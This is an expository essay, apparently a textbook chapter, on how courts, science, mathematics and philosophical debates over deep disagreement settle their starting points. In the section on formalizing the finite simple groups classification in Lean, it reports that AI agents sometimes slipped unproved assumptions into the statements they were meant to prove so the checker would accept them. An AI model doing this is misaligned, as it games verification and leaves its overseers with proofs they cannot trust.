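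Max should look for a proof that Iris will accept before trying to change her logic. He can't always find one, because some theorems of classical mathematics have no intuitionistic proof.

Ana did something similar when she set aside whether short delays add up and turned to the council's policy. We could call her dispute with Ben about the delays a disagreement about either a premise or a step in his reasoning. Melchior notes that the line between the two isn't sharp, since anyone can turn a step into a premise, as Achilles did.

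## How courts, sciences and mathematics settle their starting points

Ana and Ben can leave their dispute unsettled for years, but a judge has to decide a case, scientists have to report whether an experiment came out as predicted, and mathematicians want theorems that others can build on. All three fields need a point at which to stop asking for reasons. They differ in who chooses that point and in what it takes to reopen the question.

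### One letter in a US court

Suppose a debt-collection firm writes to Nora saying she owes $900. Under US federal law, if she disputes the debt in writing within 30 days, the firm must stop collecting until it sends her verification. Nora mails a letter disputing the debt, the firm keeps phoning, and she sues. She says the firm received her letter by the deadline, 28 February 2025, but the firm says it never arrived.

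The case starts with *pleadings*. Nora files a complaint listing her allegations, and the firm has to respond to each one. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 8, it admits any allegation that it doesn't deny, except about the amount of damages. It can deny an allegation without giving reasons, and Nora then has to prove it, although Rule 11 forbids denials without a reasonable basis. The firm may also plead both that the letter never came and, in case that fails, that it came too late. D.C. Courts' *Rule 8. General Rules of Pleading*, which is identical to the federal rule, allows separate defences "regardless of consistency". Nora can't make the firm choose between them at this stage, whereas players in Hamblin's game had to resolve their contradictions when challenged.

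Nora can next ask for *admissions*. Federal Rule 36 lets her send the firm a list of facts to admit for this case only. She asks it to admit that the address on her envelope was the firm's and that it received the letter by 28 February. If the firm doesn't respond within 30 days, it has admitted both. U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 36. Requests for Admission* sets the same limit. Silence was weak evidence of agreement when Ben let a premise pass, but here it can decide a lawsuit. vLex's *Requests for admission* cites *Carney v. Internal Revenue Service* (2001), in which a party missed the deadline and never asked to withdraw the resulting admissions. That party lost without a trial, and the appeal court upheld the result.

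Doubting a fact is also harder at this stage than it was for Ben, who could ask "why?" without penalty. The firm must deny the fact specifically or explain in detail why it can neither admit nor deny it, and it can plead ignorance only after making reasonable inquiries. If the firm denies something that Nora later proves, the court will usually make it pay her costs of proving it, unless the firm had good reason for the denial.

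D.C. Courts' *Rule 36. Requests for Admission*, which closely follows the federal text, makes an admitted fact "conclusively established", but nobody can use the admission against the firm in another case. A judge may let a party withdraw an admission if this would help the court decide the case on its merits and wouldn't prejudice the other side's case. It would have been fair to treat Ben in much the same way when he wanted to take back a concession after Ana had relied on it.

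The firm admits that the address was right but denies receiving the letter. The two sides then *stipulate*, or formally agree, that Nora posted the letter with a stamp on it on 12 February. She has a receipt, and neither side wants to pay for a post office clerk to testify.

These facts are enough for a *presumption*, which has more exact effects in law than in ordinary discussion. US courts presume that a letter reached its destination if the sender addressed it correctly, stamped it and posted it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 301, the firm now has to produce evidence that the letter didn't arrive. It produces a log of incoming post with no entry for the letter. Nora points out that the log has no entries at all for Monday 17 February, so somebody may have forgotten to fill it in that day.

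The firm asks the judge to take *judicial notice* that 17 February 2025 was a federal holiday, with no ordinary post. Evidence Rule 201, which Elias, Muller and colleagues (2025) reprint in *Article II. Judicial Notice (Rule 201)*, covers facts that are "not subject to reasonable dispute". They must be either generally known in the area or easy to check in a source that nobody could reasonably question. If a party asks and supplies the information, the judge must take notice. Nora is entitled to argue against notice, even after the judge has taken it. In a civil case the jury must then accept the fact, but in a criminal case it need not, as the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *2.4 Judicial Notice* states.

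Williams's default-and-challenge model left it unclear who decides which doubts are reasonable, and Rule 201 gives that job to the judge. But as Notter (2025) explains in *Why Trial Lawyers Should Take Greater Notice of Rule 201*, the rule covers only "adjudicative" facts, which concern the particular case, and not "legislative" facts, the general claims that judges use when they interpret or develop the law. If a judge interpreting a traffic law relied on Ana's claim that slower cars injure people less seriously, Rule 201 wouldn't require the claim to be beyond reasonable dispute.

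The jury now has evidence that the letter was posted and a log that doesn't mention it. Rule 301 required the firm to produce evidence, but it left the *burden of persuasion* with Nora, who has to convince the jury that the letter more likely than not arrived in time. If the jurors think the chances are exactly equal, she loses on this point, even if they don't believe that the letter went missing. The burden of persuasion means a court can always reach a decision, even when the evidence leaves the jurors in doubt.

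Nora can still appeal or ask for a new trial. If she later finds evidence that she couldn't have found earlier with reasonable care, such as an email in which the firm mentions her letter, she has at most a year to ask the court to reopen the judgment on that ground. After that, the result will probably stand even if it was wrong.

### Where scientists stop testing

The philosopher Karl Popper compared scientists who accept an observation to a jury that reaches a verdict. A theory such as "at sea-level pressure, pure water boils at 100 °C" covers more cases than anyone could examine, so no set of observations proves it. But it can conflict with a report that some observable event happened at a particular place and time, such as "The pure water in this flask boiled at 97 °C at noon, at sea-level pressure." In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) calls such a report a *basic statement*.

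If someone doubts the report, researchers can use it with other theories to predict something else they can observe. For example, if the thermometer was accurate, it should show 0 °C in melting ice. If it shows −3 °C, they reject the report instead of the theory. But someone could doubt that reading too, or ask whether the ice was pure. As Popper puts it, every test has to stop at "some basic statement or other which we decide to accept", and logic never compels anyone to stop at a particular statement.

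In practice, scientists stop testing at statements they are likely to agree on. If they don't agree, Popper says, they continue the tests or start again. If that fails too, the statements may not have been about anything observable. He thinks that if scientists could never agree on statements at which to stop, language would have failed as a means of communication, in a new "Babel of Tongues".

Popper offered this as an answer to a trilemma from the German philosopher Jakob Fries: we must accept basic statements dogmatically, justify them by further statements without end, or rest them on perception. Popper accepts a little of each. Stopping at a statement is dogmatic, but only until someone wants to test it. The possible tests go on without end, but this does no harm because nobody is using them to prove the statement. Perception leads people to accept a statement, but Popper denies that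 it can justify one.

Critics object that this makes the foundations of science a matter of convention. If scientists decide which reports to accept, and those reports determine which theories fail, scientists could apparently save any theory by rejecting awkward reports. Popper agrees that decisions settle the fate of theories, but replies that the decisions he describes concern particular events, whereas the conventionalists he opposed would decide to keep a general theory and then protect it from observations. Scientists also have to follow a procedure, as jurors do. For example, a single report doesn't refute a theory unless other people can reproduce the effect. Popper compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders stop when the piles are firm enough to carry the building for the time being, and can drive them deeper later.

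This is a good answer to the charge that scientists can stop wherever they like, but it is less convincing about why the stopping points are likely to be true. If looking at a thermometer only *causes* a researcher to accept a reading, it is hard to see why the reading deserves more trust than a belief caused by a blow to the head. *The Problem of the Empirical Basis* argues that Popper's theory needs to be completed by an account of experience itself. Pryor and Smithies supply one kind of account, in which seeing something can justify believing it. Adding their view to Popper's would explain why agreement among people who have looked at the thermometer deserves more trust than agreement among people who haven't, without changing laboratory practice.

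### Choosing axioms

Mathematicians trace proofs back to *axioms*, claims they use without proof. Most modern mathematics can start from a short list of axioms about sets, known as ZFC. The C stands for the *axiom of choice*, the claim that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a way to choose one member from each.

The axiom of choice asserts that, for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a way to choose one member from each. Bertrand Russell explained the difficulty with shoes and socks. If someone owns infinitely many pairs of shoes, "take the left one" chooses a shoe from every pair. The two socks in a pair are exactly alike, so no such rule is available, and the axiom asserts that a choice exists without giving one. When the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the axiom in a proof in 1904, several leading French mathematicians objected that nobody could say what had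 been chosen. Zermelo replied in 1908 that mathematicians had long relied on the principle without stating it, and that important results needed it.

*Axioms and Computation*, part of the documentation for the proof-checking program Lean, still makes this complaint when it remarks that choice "magically produces" an object from the bare claim that there is one. Iris had the same complaint about Max's first proof, which showed that a pair of numbers existed without finding it. The two issues are closely connected. In an example in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), Lean lists choice among the axioms behind a short proof of "p or not p". The command that produces this list works for any proof in Lean, so Iris can at least see which axioms she is being asked to accept.

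The axiom of choice also has a consequence that many people find absurd. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used it to prove that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls, each as big as the first. Someone could treat this result as Ben treated Ana's conclusion and reject the axiom because of it. Most mathematicians keep the axiom and accept that the pieces are so irregular they have no defined volume.

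The other axioms of set theory can't settle whether to accept the axiom of choice. Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that if they are consistent, adding choice doesn't produce a contradiction, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that adding its denial doesn't either. Any argument for choice therefore has to come from somewhere else. Gödel suggested in 1947 that mathematicians could accept an axiom for its consequences, much as physicists accept a theory. The best evidence would be consequences that mathematicians can also prove without the axiom, but only with much more work. The American philosopher Penelope Maddy calls such support *extrinsic* in *Believing the Axioms* (1988) and distinguishes it from *intrinsic* support, which comes from the idea of a set itself.

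Extrinsic support for an axiom isn't circular if there is an independent reason to believe the axiom's consequences, as there is in Gödel's best case. But mathematicians also value the axiom of choice because it gives them tidy general theorems, such as the theorem that every vector space has a basis, which they can't prove without choice or something equally strong. Wanting a theorem is a weaker reason to believe an axiom than having checked the theorem independently. It may still be a good reason to *use* the axiom, and a mathematician who dislikes the axiom can see what is provable without it.

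### Working back from a theorem

Ana searched for premises that Ben accepted. In *reverse mathematics*, which the American logician Harvey Friedman began in the 1970s, mathematicians search for the weakest axioms that prove a given theorem. They start from base axioms that guarantee the existence of, roughly, only those sets whose members a computer program could identify. If the base can't prove the theorem, they look for an extra axiom that, together with the base, can. They then try to prove the extra axiom from the theorem and the base. If they succeed, no weaker addition would have been enough, because any addition that lets the base prove the theorem also lets it prove the axiom.

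One example is the theorem that a sequence of numbers approaches a limit if it never falls and never passes some fixed bound. The extra axiom it needs amounts to saying that for any endless list of whole numbers without repeats, there is a set of exactly the numbers on the list. This goes beyond the base because, even when a program produces the list, there may be no program that can tell which numbers will never appear. If 2 hasn't appeared after a billion steps, it could still appear later.

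The theorem gives us the set as follows:

1. Take a list of positive whole numbers without repeats, say 3, 1, 4, and so on.
2. Keep a running total, adding 1/2^k whenever the number k turns up. Here the total goes 1/8, 5/8, 11/16, and so on.
3. The total never falls, and it can't pass 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. By the theorem, it approaches a limit, L.
4. To find out whether 2 is on the list, follow the list until the total is less than 1/4 below L. If 2 hasn't turned up by then, it never will, because it would add 1/4 and push the total past L.

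The same method works for every number, so L determines the whole set. Anyone who accepts the base and the theorem therefore has to accept the axiom. This doesn't show that the axiom is true, since a person who doubts it can give up the theorem. But it does show exactly what that person has to give up. Ana and Ben could rarely work this out for their own premises.

### What it costs to write out every step

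Published proofs leave out steps that experts can fill in. On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version of one of the longest proofs in mathematics, the *classification of finite simple groups*, with every step written out and checked by the program Lean. Groups describe symmetry, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built. The theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

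According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which formalized it in 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code, or nearly 2,900 lines for each original page. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that 15 people once spent six years on a checked proof of one early part of the classification. A team using AI tools then spent seven months on that part and three other theorems.

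The agents sometimes made their task easier by adding unproved assumptions to the statements they had to prove. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) compares this to proving that a bridge can carry heavy lorries by first assuming that its piers are strong enough. Lean accepted the proofs because the conclusions followed from the assumptions, but nobody had proved the assumptions themselves. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that relied on them. Sextus's mode of hypothesis covers such unproved assumptions, and Lean can't detect them if they are openly part of the statement.

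Most of the errors in the published proof were small, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Axiom counted 34 noteworthy places where it had to depart from the literature. In one, as 机器之心 explains, Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith had stated in a lemma that two quantities were equal, and the agents found a case in which they weren't. Replacing the equality with an inequality corrected the lemma, but a later argument had used the equality, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the remaining cases.

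The most serious error had stood for 40 years in John Walter's 1986 proof of the unbalanced group theorem. Walter assumed that a certain operation on groups from one family always led to simple groups in the same family. The agents found an exception. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, stresses that the theorem is true and only Walter's proof was wrong. Axiom consulted two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and proved the theorem in a different way.

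Lean doesn't remove the need to stop somewhere. It checks that the proof establishes the statement in the code, but people have to judge whether that statement is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. Someone who writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers" has written something false, because Lean counts 0 as one of them and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For the classification, the definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines, which is a lot to read but far less than 43.1 million. According to the post, the strongest evidence for these definitions is that the code proves the theorem from them, presumably because a mistaken definition would probably have made the statement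 false.

Lean's axioms also remain as assumptions. The mathematician Mario Carneiro notes in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2022) that they are consistent if and only if ZFC is still consistent after adding any finite number of certain very large sets. Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A proof that Lean's axioms are consistent would therefore need assumptions beyond them, and someone could ask for a proof of those.

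### Agreement and authority

Nora and the firm agreed about when she posted her letter, so both could go on reasoning from that fact. They never agreed about whether it arrived, and the verdict ended that question only because the law gives juries the power to end it. A verdict binds the loser, who may reasonably still think it was mistaken. Court rules can also treat a party as agreeing when it doesn't. If the firm had ignored Nora's request for 30 days, the rules would have treated it as admitting that it had received the letter, whatever it believed.

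Scientists and mathematicians also make decisions, but nobody can impose them as a judge can. A researcher who rejects a thermometer reading can test it again, and a mathematician who rejects the axiom of choice can work without it. Both may find it hard to get other people to use their results, which puts pressure on them to conform, but the question stays open, whereas Nora's is closed after a year.

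Authority suits her case, because she needs to know whether the firm may keep phoning. It suits a theorem less well, although mathematicians have often had to rely on something like it. Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* treats the classification as a chance to study the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics. Few people could have checked 15,000 pages, so most took the specialists' word for the result. The specialists were right about the theorem, but the trust that let others use it also made it easier for Walter's error to last.

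## Disputes in which too little is shared

Nora and the debt-collection firm never agreed on whether her letter arrived, but they agreed on much else, including what a postal receipt shows and that a court could decide the matter. Most disputes have a background of agreement like this. Some philosophers think a few disputes lack it, and that argument can't resolve them.

The American philosopher Robert Fogelin called these disputes *deep disagreements* in a short 1985 essay, *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (reprinted 2005). Philosophers still argue about the essay, and *CFP* (2026), a journal's call for papers on its first 40 years, calls it a landmark.

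### Fogelin's argument

Fogelin begins by asking what makes an ordinary argument possible. A man out shopping takes a certain road because he wants to pick up the fish last. Someone tells him to go to the supermarket last instead, or the ice cream will melt. They can argue because they both know the local roads and both prefer fresh fish and frozen ice cream, though neither would normally mention it. From examples like this, Fogelin argues roughly as follows:

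1. People can argue only against a background of shared beliefs and preferences, including shared ways of settling disagreements.
2. The less of this background two people share, the less possible it is for them to argue.
3. In some disagreements, the two sides conflict over the background itself.
4. So argument can't resolve those disagreements.

Baseball records illustrate the first step. If two people disagree about how many triples a player hit last year, they can look it up. A record book can contain mistakes, and people can prove them. But Fogelin thinks that if someone asked why we should trust record books at all, we would dismiss the question.

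For the second step, Fogelin looks at how people criticise each other. If Ana calls Ben pig-headed, she means that he has heard reasons that ought to convince *him*, given what he accepts elsewhere. If he accepts nothing that would give those reasons any force, the accusation makes no sense. Fogelin therefore claims not just that some arguments never end, but that people who lack the shared background aren't really arguing, even if they go on using words like "proves".

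The third step needs examples, because a disagreement that is heated, or that lasts because somebody is stubborn, isn't necessarily deep. In a deep disagreement, both sides may be unbiased, consistent and careful. Fogelin's main examples are abortion and racial quotas. People who disagree about abortion can agree about when a fetus has a heartbeat and when it could survive outside the womb. They can even agree that human life is sacred and still disagree about whether a fetus has the moral status of a person.

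Opponents of quotas argue that quotas are unfair to individuals, since they benefit some people who never suffered from prejudice and disadvantage others who never gained from it. Supporters can accept these facts and reply that prejudice harmed people as members of a group, so the group has a claim to redress. Fogelin thinks opponents assume that only individuals have moral claims, while supporters assume that groups can have them too.

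According to Fogelin, if the two sides bring these assumptions into the open to argue about them, they won't find one isolated claim to examine. Someone who believes that a soul enters the embryo at conception holds this belief as part of a religious tradition, in which many beliefs and ways of living support one another.

He doesn't think such disagreements are common, or that they spoil every conversation between the people who have them. For example, someone who thinks conserving natural resources is impious because the Second Coming is near might still be an expert on short-term leases.

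### Two ways to read the argument

Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, finds two arguments in Fogelin's essay. On one reading, the problem is the kind of claim in dispute, because nobody can argue for or against a framework claim. On the other, the problem is that the two people have too little in common, whatever kind of claim they are discussing. On this second reading, argument gets harder as common ground shrinks, and may become impossible in practice even if it remains possible in principle.

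In *What are Deep Disagreements?*, Arroyo (2024) also finds both ideas in the essay and traces the first to older philosophy. The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre told of a student who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Resistance. Sartre considered principles that might decide it, such as loving one's neighbour, and found that none favoured either choice. He concluded that the student could only follow his feelings. But the story shows only that the reasons Sartre tried didn't settle the matter, and somebody might have found a better one.

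A dispute can fit one of these readings and not the other. *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements* (Davson-Galle 1992) gives the example of Jack and Jill, who share many moral principles and agree that people know such principles by intuition. Jack's intuition tells him that eating meat is wrong, and Jill's tells her that it isn't. They have plenty of common ground, but none of it helps with this question. Ana and Ben are in much the same position over whether lost minutes can add up to a broken leg.

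Fogelin's own examples also fit the second reading badly. Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal logic*, points out that people who disagree about abortion and quotas share many beliefs and preferences, and that some of them argue extremely well. They lack a shared premise that would settle the matter, which is much more common than lacking a shared background.

### The regress again

Aikin argues that deep disagreement is another form of the regress of premises. Ana's series of reasons normally ends at something Ben accepts. A framework claim can also end the series, but only for someone who accepts it. In a deep disagreement the other side doesn't accept it, so the series has no stopping point.

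The problem arises only if an argument has to use premises that the other side accepts. If premises only had to be true and support the conclusion, Ana could stop at a true framework claim whether or not Ben agreed. Aikin still requires premises that the other side accepts, because ignoring what another person can recognise as a reason fails to respect them, and because conclusions are more likely to last if people reached them from reasons they accept.

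Aikin also replies to Feldman's example of the argument on a blackboard. Suppose it says "A or B; not B; so A". A visitor who notices a third possibility, C, will think the argument ignores it. But if the class ruled out C before the visitor came in, the argument was good enough for the class. Aikin concludes that we sometimes need to know an argument's history to judge it. Feldman could answer that the class used an unstated premise, "not C", which the visitor can judge like any other. The requirement seems easier to defend as a condition for persuading someone than as a condition for a good argument.

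### Claims that work like hinges

Fogelin took the idea of a framework from *On Certainty*, the notes Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in the last year and a half of his life. Wittgenstein noticed that people don't normally question certain claims, such as that they have two hands or have never been to the moon. He compared these claims to hinges, which have to stay in place for a door to turn.

Claims like "I have hands" are hard to support because nothing is more certain than they are. Someone who seriously doubted that he had hands could look at them, but he would have no better reason to trust his eyes than to believe he had hands. If a premise has to be more certain than the conclusion, as Aristotle thought, no premise can support a claim that is as certain as anything could be.

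Different people may have different hinges. Someone who grew up in a religious community might be as sure that God exists as that she has hands, and may never have thought of either as a conclusion. If reasons count only against a background of hinges, it seems she and an atheist can't reason with each other about God.

Pritchard, in *Wittgensteinian hinge epistemology and deep disagreement*, agrees that people don't hold their hinges for reasons, but thinks they can still resolve disagreements about them indirectly. He holds that all hinges express one general commitment, that we aren't radically mistaken in what we believe. What this commits a person to depends on their other beliefs. Someone who wakes up in hospital after a serious car accident, for example, may sensibly check whether they still have hands. If space travel became common, people might have to think about whether they had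 ever been to the moon. Changing someone's ordinary beliefs can therefore gradually change their hinges.

This is a plausible account of how people gain or lose a religious faith, which seldom happens because of one argument about God. But the general commitment isn't much use as a shared premise, because when two people are each sure that they aren't radically mistaken, each is sure only about their own beliefs. Their arguments have to start from ordinary beliefs they share. Pritchard argues that there must be many of these, since people who disagreed about nearly everything couldn't understand each other.

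It is also doubtful whether Fogelin's examples involve hinges. Lugg notes that Wittgenstein was interested in propositions that it makes no sense to deny, whereas reasonable people doubt whether groups have moral claims.

### Disagreement about how to find things out

The American philosopher Michael Lynch traces deep disagreements to basic principles about which methods to trust. In his 2010 example, Cain and Abel are arguing about the age of the Earth. Abel says it is 7,000 years old, and Cain replies that the fossil record shows it is far older. Abel accepts that inferring the past from fossils sometimes works, but thinks the Holy Book overrides any other evidence about the distant past. Cain thinks the book is unreliable on the subject.

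Melchior (2024), in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, sets out the four conditions that make a disagreement deep for Lynch:

- Both sides want the same thing, such as the truth about the past.
- They trust different methods, which can give incompatible answers.
- No further principle that they both accept would settle which method to use.
- Each side can defend its own principle only by arguing in a circle.

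The circle arises because an argument for a method needs evidence, and getting evidence requires some method. Suppose I want to show that my memory is reliable. I could compare what I remember with my old diaries, but to work out how often my memory was right, I have to remember the earlier comparisons. The speaker who predicted that Peter would be late ran into the same circle by defending arguments from past patterns with another argument of that kind. Using a second method to defend the first only delays the problem, because someone can ask me to defend the second.

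A circular defence is also too easy to give. Someone who makes decisions with a fortune-telling ball can ask the ball whether it is reliable, and it may well answer yes. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought it would be ridiculous to settle a doubt about a man's honesty by asking the man.

Popa doubts that real disputes go in circles. People can use one method to check another, such as sight to check memory. And if Cain and Abel kept asking for reasons, they would move from how to date the Earth to how to choose a method of dating it, then to how to make choices of that kind, without having to return to an earlier question. This seems right, but an endless series of questions would help Cain no more than a circle would. The checks between sight, memory and inference also form a larger circle, which a coherentist would welcome but a sceptic wouldn't.

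But Cain is better placed than Abel. Abel uses his eyes to read the book, remembers what it says and infers from footprints that somebody has walked past. Since Abel already relies on inference from physical evidence, Cain doesn't have to defend it in general. He only has to ask why it should fail for the distant past. Abel might answer that God made the Earth look old, and then no fossil could change his mind. But that would be a new claim, and Cain could ask whether the book says so.

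Lynch's account doesn't obviously cover moral disputes. Ranalli, in *What is Deep Disagreement?* (2018), prefers it to the hinge account but thinks that it struggles with the variety of deep disagreements. Jack and Jill, for example, disagree about whether eating meat is wrong but agree about how to find out. Caprioglio Panizza, in *Deep Moral Disagreement and Unthinkable Possibilities* (2025), proposes that most deep moral disagreements arise because each side can consider a course of action that the other finds unthinkable. Suppose two sisters are deciding how to look after their mother. One can't consider a nursing home, and the other can't consider giving up her job. Listing the pros and cons of both won't help much, because each sister doesn't regard one of them as an option. This may explain why good arguments sometimes have no effect, but the sisters' views could still change. The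 sister who can't consider a nursing home might visit one and find that she can imagine her mother living there.

### Common ground as a result

Lugg thinks people often produce common ground by arguing, and so rejects Fogelin's view that they need it before they can argue. As they argue, they separate ideas they had run together, find unexpected strengths in the other side's position and weaknesses in their own, and revise their views. Lugg sees no way to settle the dispute about quotas at present, but thinks the two sides could look for arguments that don't depend on whether groups have rights, or negotiate a position that both can live with for a while.

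Davson-Galle asks how this is supposed to work. Suppose Jill argues that people shouldn't have equal legal rights because they aren't equally clever. Jack replies that she is confusing equal rights with equal abilities. If she already accepts the distinction and was careless, he is relying on common ground. If she doesn't accept it, he can try to argue for it from something else she accepts. If there is no such thing, he can only present the distinction and hope she sees it. Davson-Galle calls this last step non-rational, because Jill would accept the distinction without having a reason for it.

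The challenge is a good one, but it uses "non-rational" too broadly. Davson-Galle compares the last step both to a religious conversion and to opening a blind so that someone can see that it is raining. Someone who sees rain has very good grounds for believing it is raining, even though nobody has given her an argument. If Jill comes to see a distinction in the same way, Lugg can fairly count that as progress through discussion.

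Davson-Galle also allows what Locke called *ad hominem* arguments, which require the two people to share some logic but no substantial premise about the subject.

### Suspending judgement together

A different reply is that argument doesn't have to produce a winner. Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, imagines two people who disagree about which team won baseball's 1955 World Series. They consult a trusted encyclopedia, which supports one of them, and then an equally trusted source, which supports the other. Until they have reason to distrust one of the sources, they should both suspend judgement. They have then resolved their disagreement, since they have the same attitude to the issue, even though the issue itself is unresolved because they still don't know who won.

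Feldman thinks the same is true of framework claims. The evidence about whether groups have moral claims either supports the idea, counts against it or is neutral, so there is a rational response that both people should agree on. A rational resolution is therefore available, even if they are too stubborn to adopt it.

Henderson objects that suspending judgement is a very thin kind of resolution. Two people who suspend judgement about a claim have agreed only that it is either true or false. They could have suspended judgement as soon as they learned that they disagreed, before exchanging any arguments. Fogelin was asking whether argument could lead them to agree on something substantial, and Feldman's answer doesn't show that it could.

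This objection seems decisive when people have to act. If Ana and Ben suspend judgement about whether small delays add up, the road still needs a speed limit. Leaving it at 50 would give Ben what he wanted, and lowering it would give Ana what she wanted.

Melchior adds that if the scientist and the creationist both suspended judgement about the age of the Earth, it would be implausible to call their dispute rationally resolved. Feldman needn't disagree, because he recommends suspending judgement only when the evidence is balanced, and here it strongly favours the scientist. But that doesn't help Cain convince Abel, who disagrees with him about what the evidence is.

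### Choosing a method without knowing which is yours

Lynch accepts that Cain and Abel can't settle their dispute with evidence, but thinks they can still give each other practical reasons. He adapts an idea from Rawls, who asked which principles of justice people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Lynch asks which methods of inquiry people would choose if they didn't know which methods were reliable in their world or which ones they would want to use. He thinks they would choose methods that people can repeat, check in public and apply to many questions. He thinks they would also want methods that anyone can use, rather than ones that only prophets can use, because they wouldn't know whether they would be prophets.

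The exercise favours inference from fossils over private revelation, and it could help a town decide what its schools should teach. But it doesn't give Abel a reason to think the Earth is old. He can also refuse to take part. If he believes the book is the word of God, he may think that pretending not to know this would leave out the most important fact about how to find things out.

### Going to look

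Popa's answer to deep disagreement is similar to how Mary and John settled their dispute about the party, which was by counting the guests. People who disagree about whether a living room has a fireplace can go and look together without first agreeing on a theory of perception.

Popa also extends the idea that premises Ben already accepts can only remind him of what he agreed to. If he rejects the premises, there are now two disagreements. Popa concludes that every real disagreement is deep and that argument never resolves one, though it can show people what they disagree about and where to look. Popa ignores the possibility that Ben will accept a premise he first rejected once he hears what supports it.

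The advice to go and look is still good, but Popa admits that some disagreements have no facts to look at. Even when there are facts, people may disagree about what they show. Scientists have built a continuous record of more than 12,000 years by matching the rings of living and long-dead European trees. Cain could show Abel the wood and count the rings with him, but Abel might then ask how anyone knows that trees have always grown one ring a year.

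### Whether "deep disagreement" is one thing

Melchior thinks philosophers should stop using the term "deep disagreement". Fogelin introduced it with a definition, but later philosophers have treated it like "knowledge" or "truth", words that everyone uses and whose meaning we can test against examples. Philosophers don't even agree on the examples. Fogelin chose abortion and quotas, while more recent writers often choose creationism. Some disagreements may well be about hinges and others about methods, in which case the rival theories describe different things.

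In *Rationally irresolvable disagreement*, Melchior (2023) would study these kinds of disagreement separately and ask directly which disagreements rational people can't resolve. Melchior makes small changes to the dispute about the age of the Earth to show what makes a disagreement resolvable. If the creationist accepted one geological method that can override the Bible, or if both people trusted a religious leader who is also a trained geologist, the disagreement would be easy to resolve, although everything else about their views could stay the same.

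The paper also distinguishes subjective rationality, which means following one's own standards, from objective rationality, which means believing what one's evidence supports. This distinction explains part of the disagreement between Feldman and Fogelin. Feldman can say that Abel should change his mind because he is asking what the evidence supports, whereas Fogelin is asking what reasons could move Abel, and by Abel's own standards there may be none.

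Melchior is right that the label "deep disagreement" can hide these differences. Before 1985, people who called a disagreement deep usually meant that it was bitter, important and hard to end, which doesn't explain why it was hard to end. Cain would do better to ask whether Abel rejects a premise, a method or a source, because each calls for a different reply.

### Arguing for a first principle

Fogelin's conclusion would follow more easily if nobody could argue for a claim that rests on nothing more basic. Philosophers have tried to argue for such claims since Aristotle, who defended the principle of non-contradiction against people who denied it. As he states it in book Γ of the *Metaphysics*, the same thing can't both belong and not belong to the same subject at the same time and in the same respect. He replied that people who demanded a proof lacked education, because they didn't know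 that not everything can be proved. A direct proof of this principle would also seem to assume it.

He thought he could still refute anyone who denied it, provided they were willing to speak:

1. Ask the opponent to say something that has a meaning for both people. One word is enough, such as "human".
2. Suppose the word means "two-footed animal". Then anything that is human must be a two-footed animal.
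3. So the same thing can't be human and also not be a two-footed animal.
4. The opponent therefore has to admit that at least one contradiction is impossible.

Aristotle's refutation takes its premise from the opponent, who only has to say something meaningful, much as the challenger supplies the basic claims in Lorenzen and Lorenz's game. An opponent who refuses to do so has no position to refute, and Aristotle compares such a person to a plant. He adds that people who say they reject the principle of non-contradiction don't behave as if they did. They avoid walking into wells, which suggests that they don't think falling in is both good and not good.

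The argument is effective against someone who thinks every contradiction is true. It is weaker against Graham Priest, who thinks only a few are. One of his examples is the sentence "This sentence is false", which seems to be false if it is true and true if it is false. Since he accepts only a few contradictions, Priest can still use "human" with a definite meaning and avoid walking into wells. Someone who doubts the principle could also question the third step, which moves from "must be" to "can't also not be".

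Reid thought that first principles can't be proved directly, but that people can reason about them in other ways, and in 1785 he listed five. We can show that someone who rejects a principle accepts another that is no more worthy of belief, or that rejecting it has absurd consequences. We can also point out that people of all times and places have believed it, that children believe it before anyone could have taught them, or that nobody can live without relying on it.

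He used the first way against philosophers who trusted reason but doubted the senses. He said the two faculties "came both out of the same shop", so trusting only one was arbitrary. A thorough sceptic could escape this argument by distrusting both, but most people who doubt one faculty are relying on another. Universal agreement is weaker support, since nearly everyone believed for a long time that the Earth stood still.

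The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick discussed this problem in ethics in his 1879 paper *The Establishment of Ethical First Principles*. If a principle is first, it doesn't depend on any other claim, so it is hard to see how anyone could argue for it. Sidgwick answered that a person may need help to see that a principle is true even if the principle itself needs no support. Suppose someone finds it obvious that we should prevent the pain of rational beings. She may then realise that being rational makes no difference to whether pain is bad, and conclude that we should prevent all pain. She now regards the wider rule as the principle and the narrower one as a consequence, although she reasoned from the narrower to the wider.

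Sidgwick's other method was to agree on the marks of a genuine first principle and then see which claims have them. If people disagree about the marks, the regress could start again. The first method can fail too, because the other person might decide that being rational does matter, or give up the narrower rule. But it shows that an argument for a first principle can start from any nearby claim the other person accepts, even one that is no more basic than the principle.

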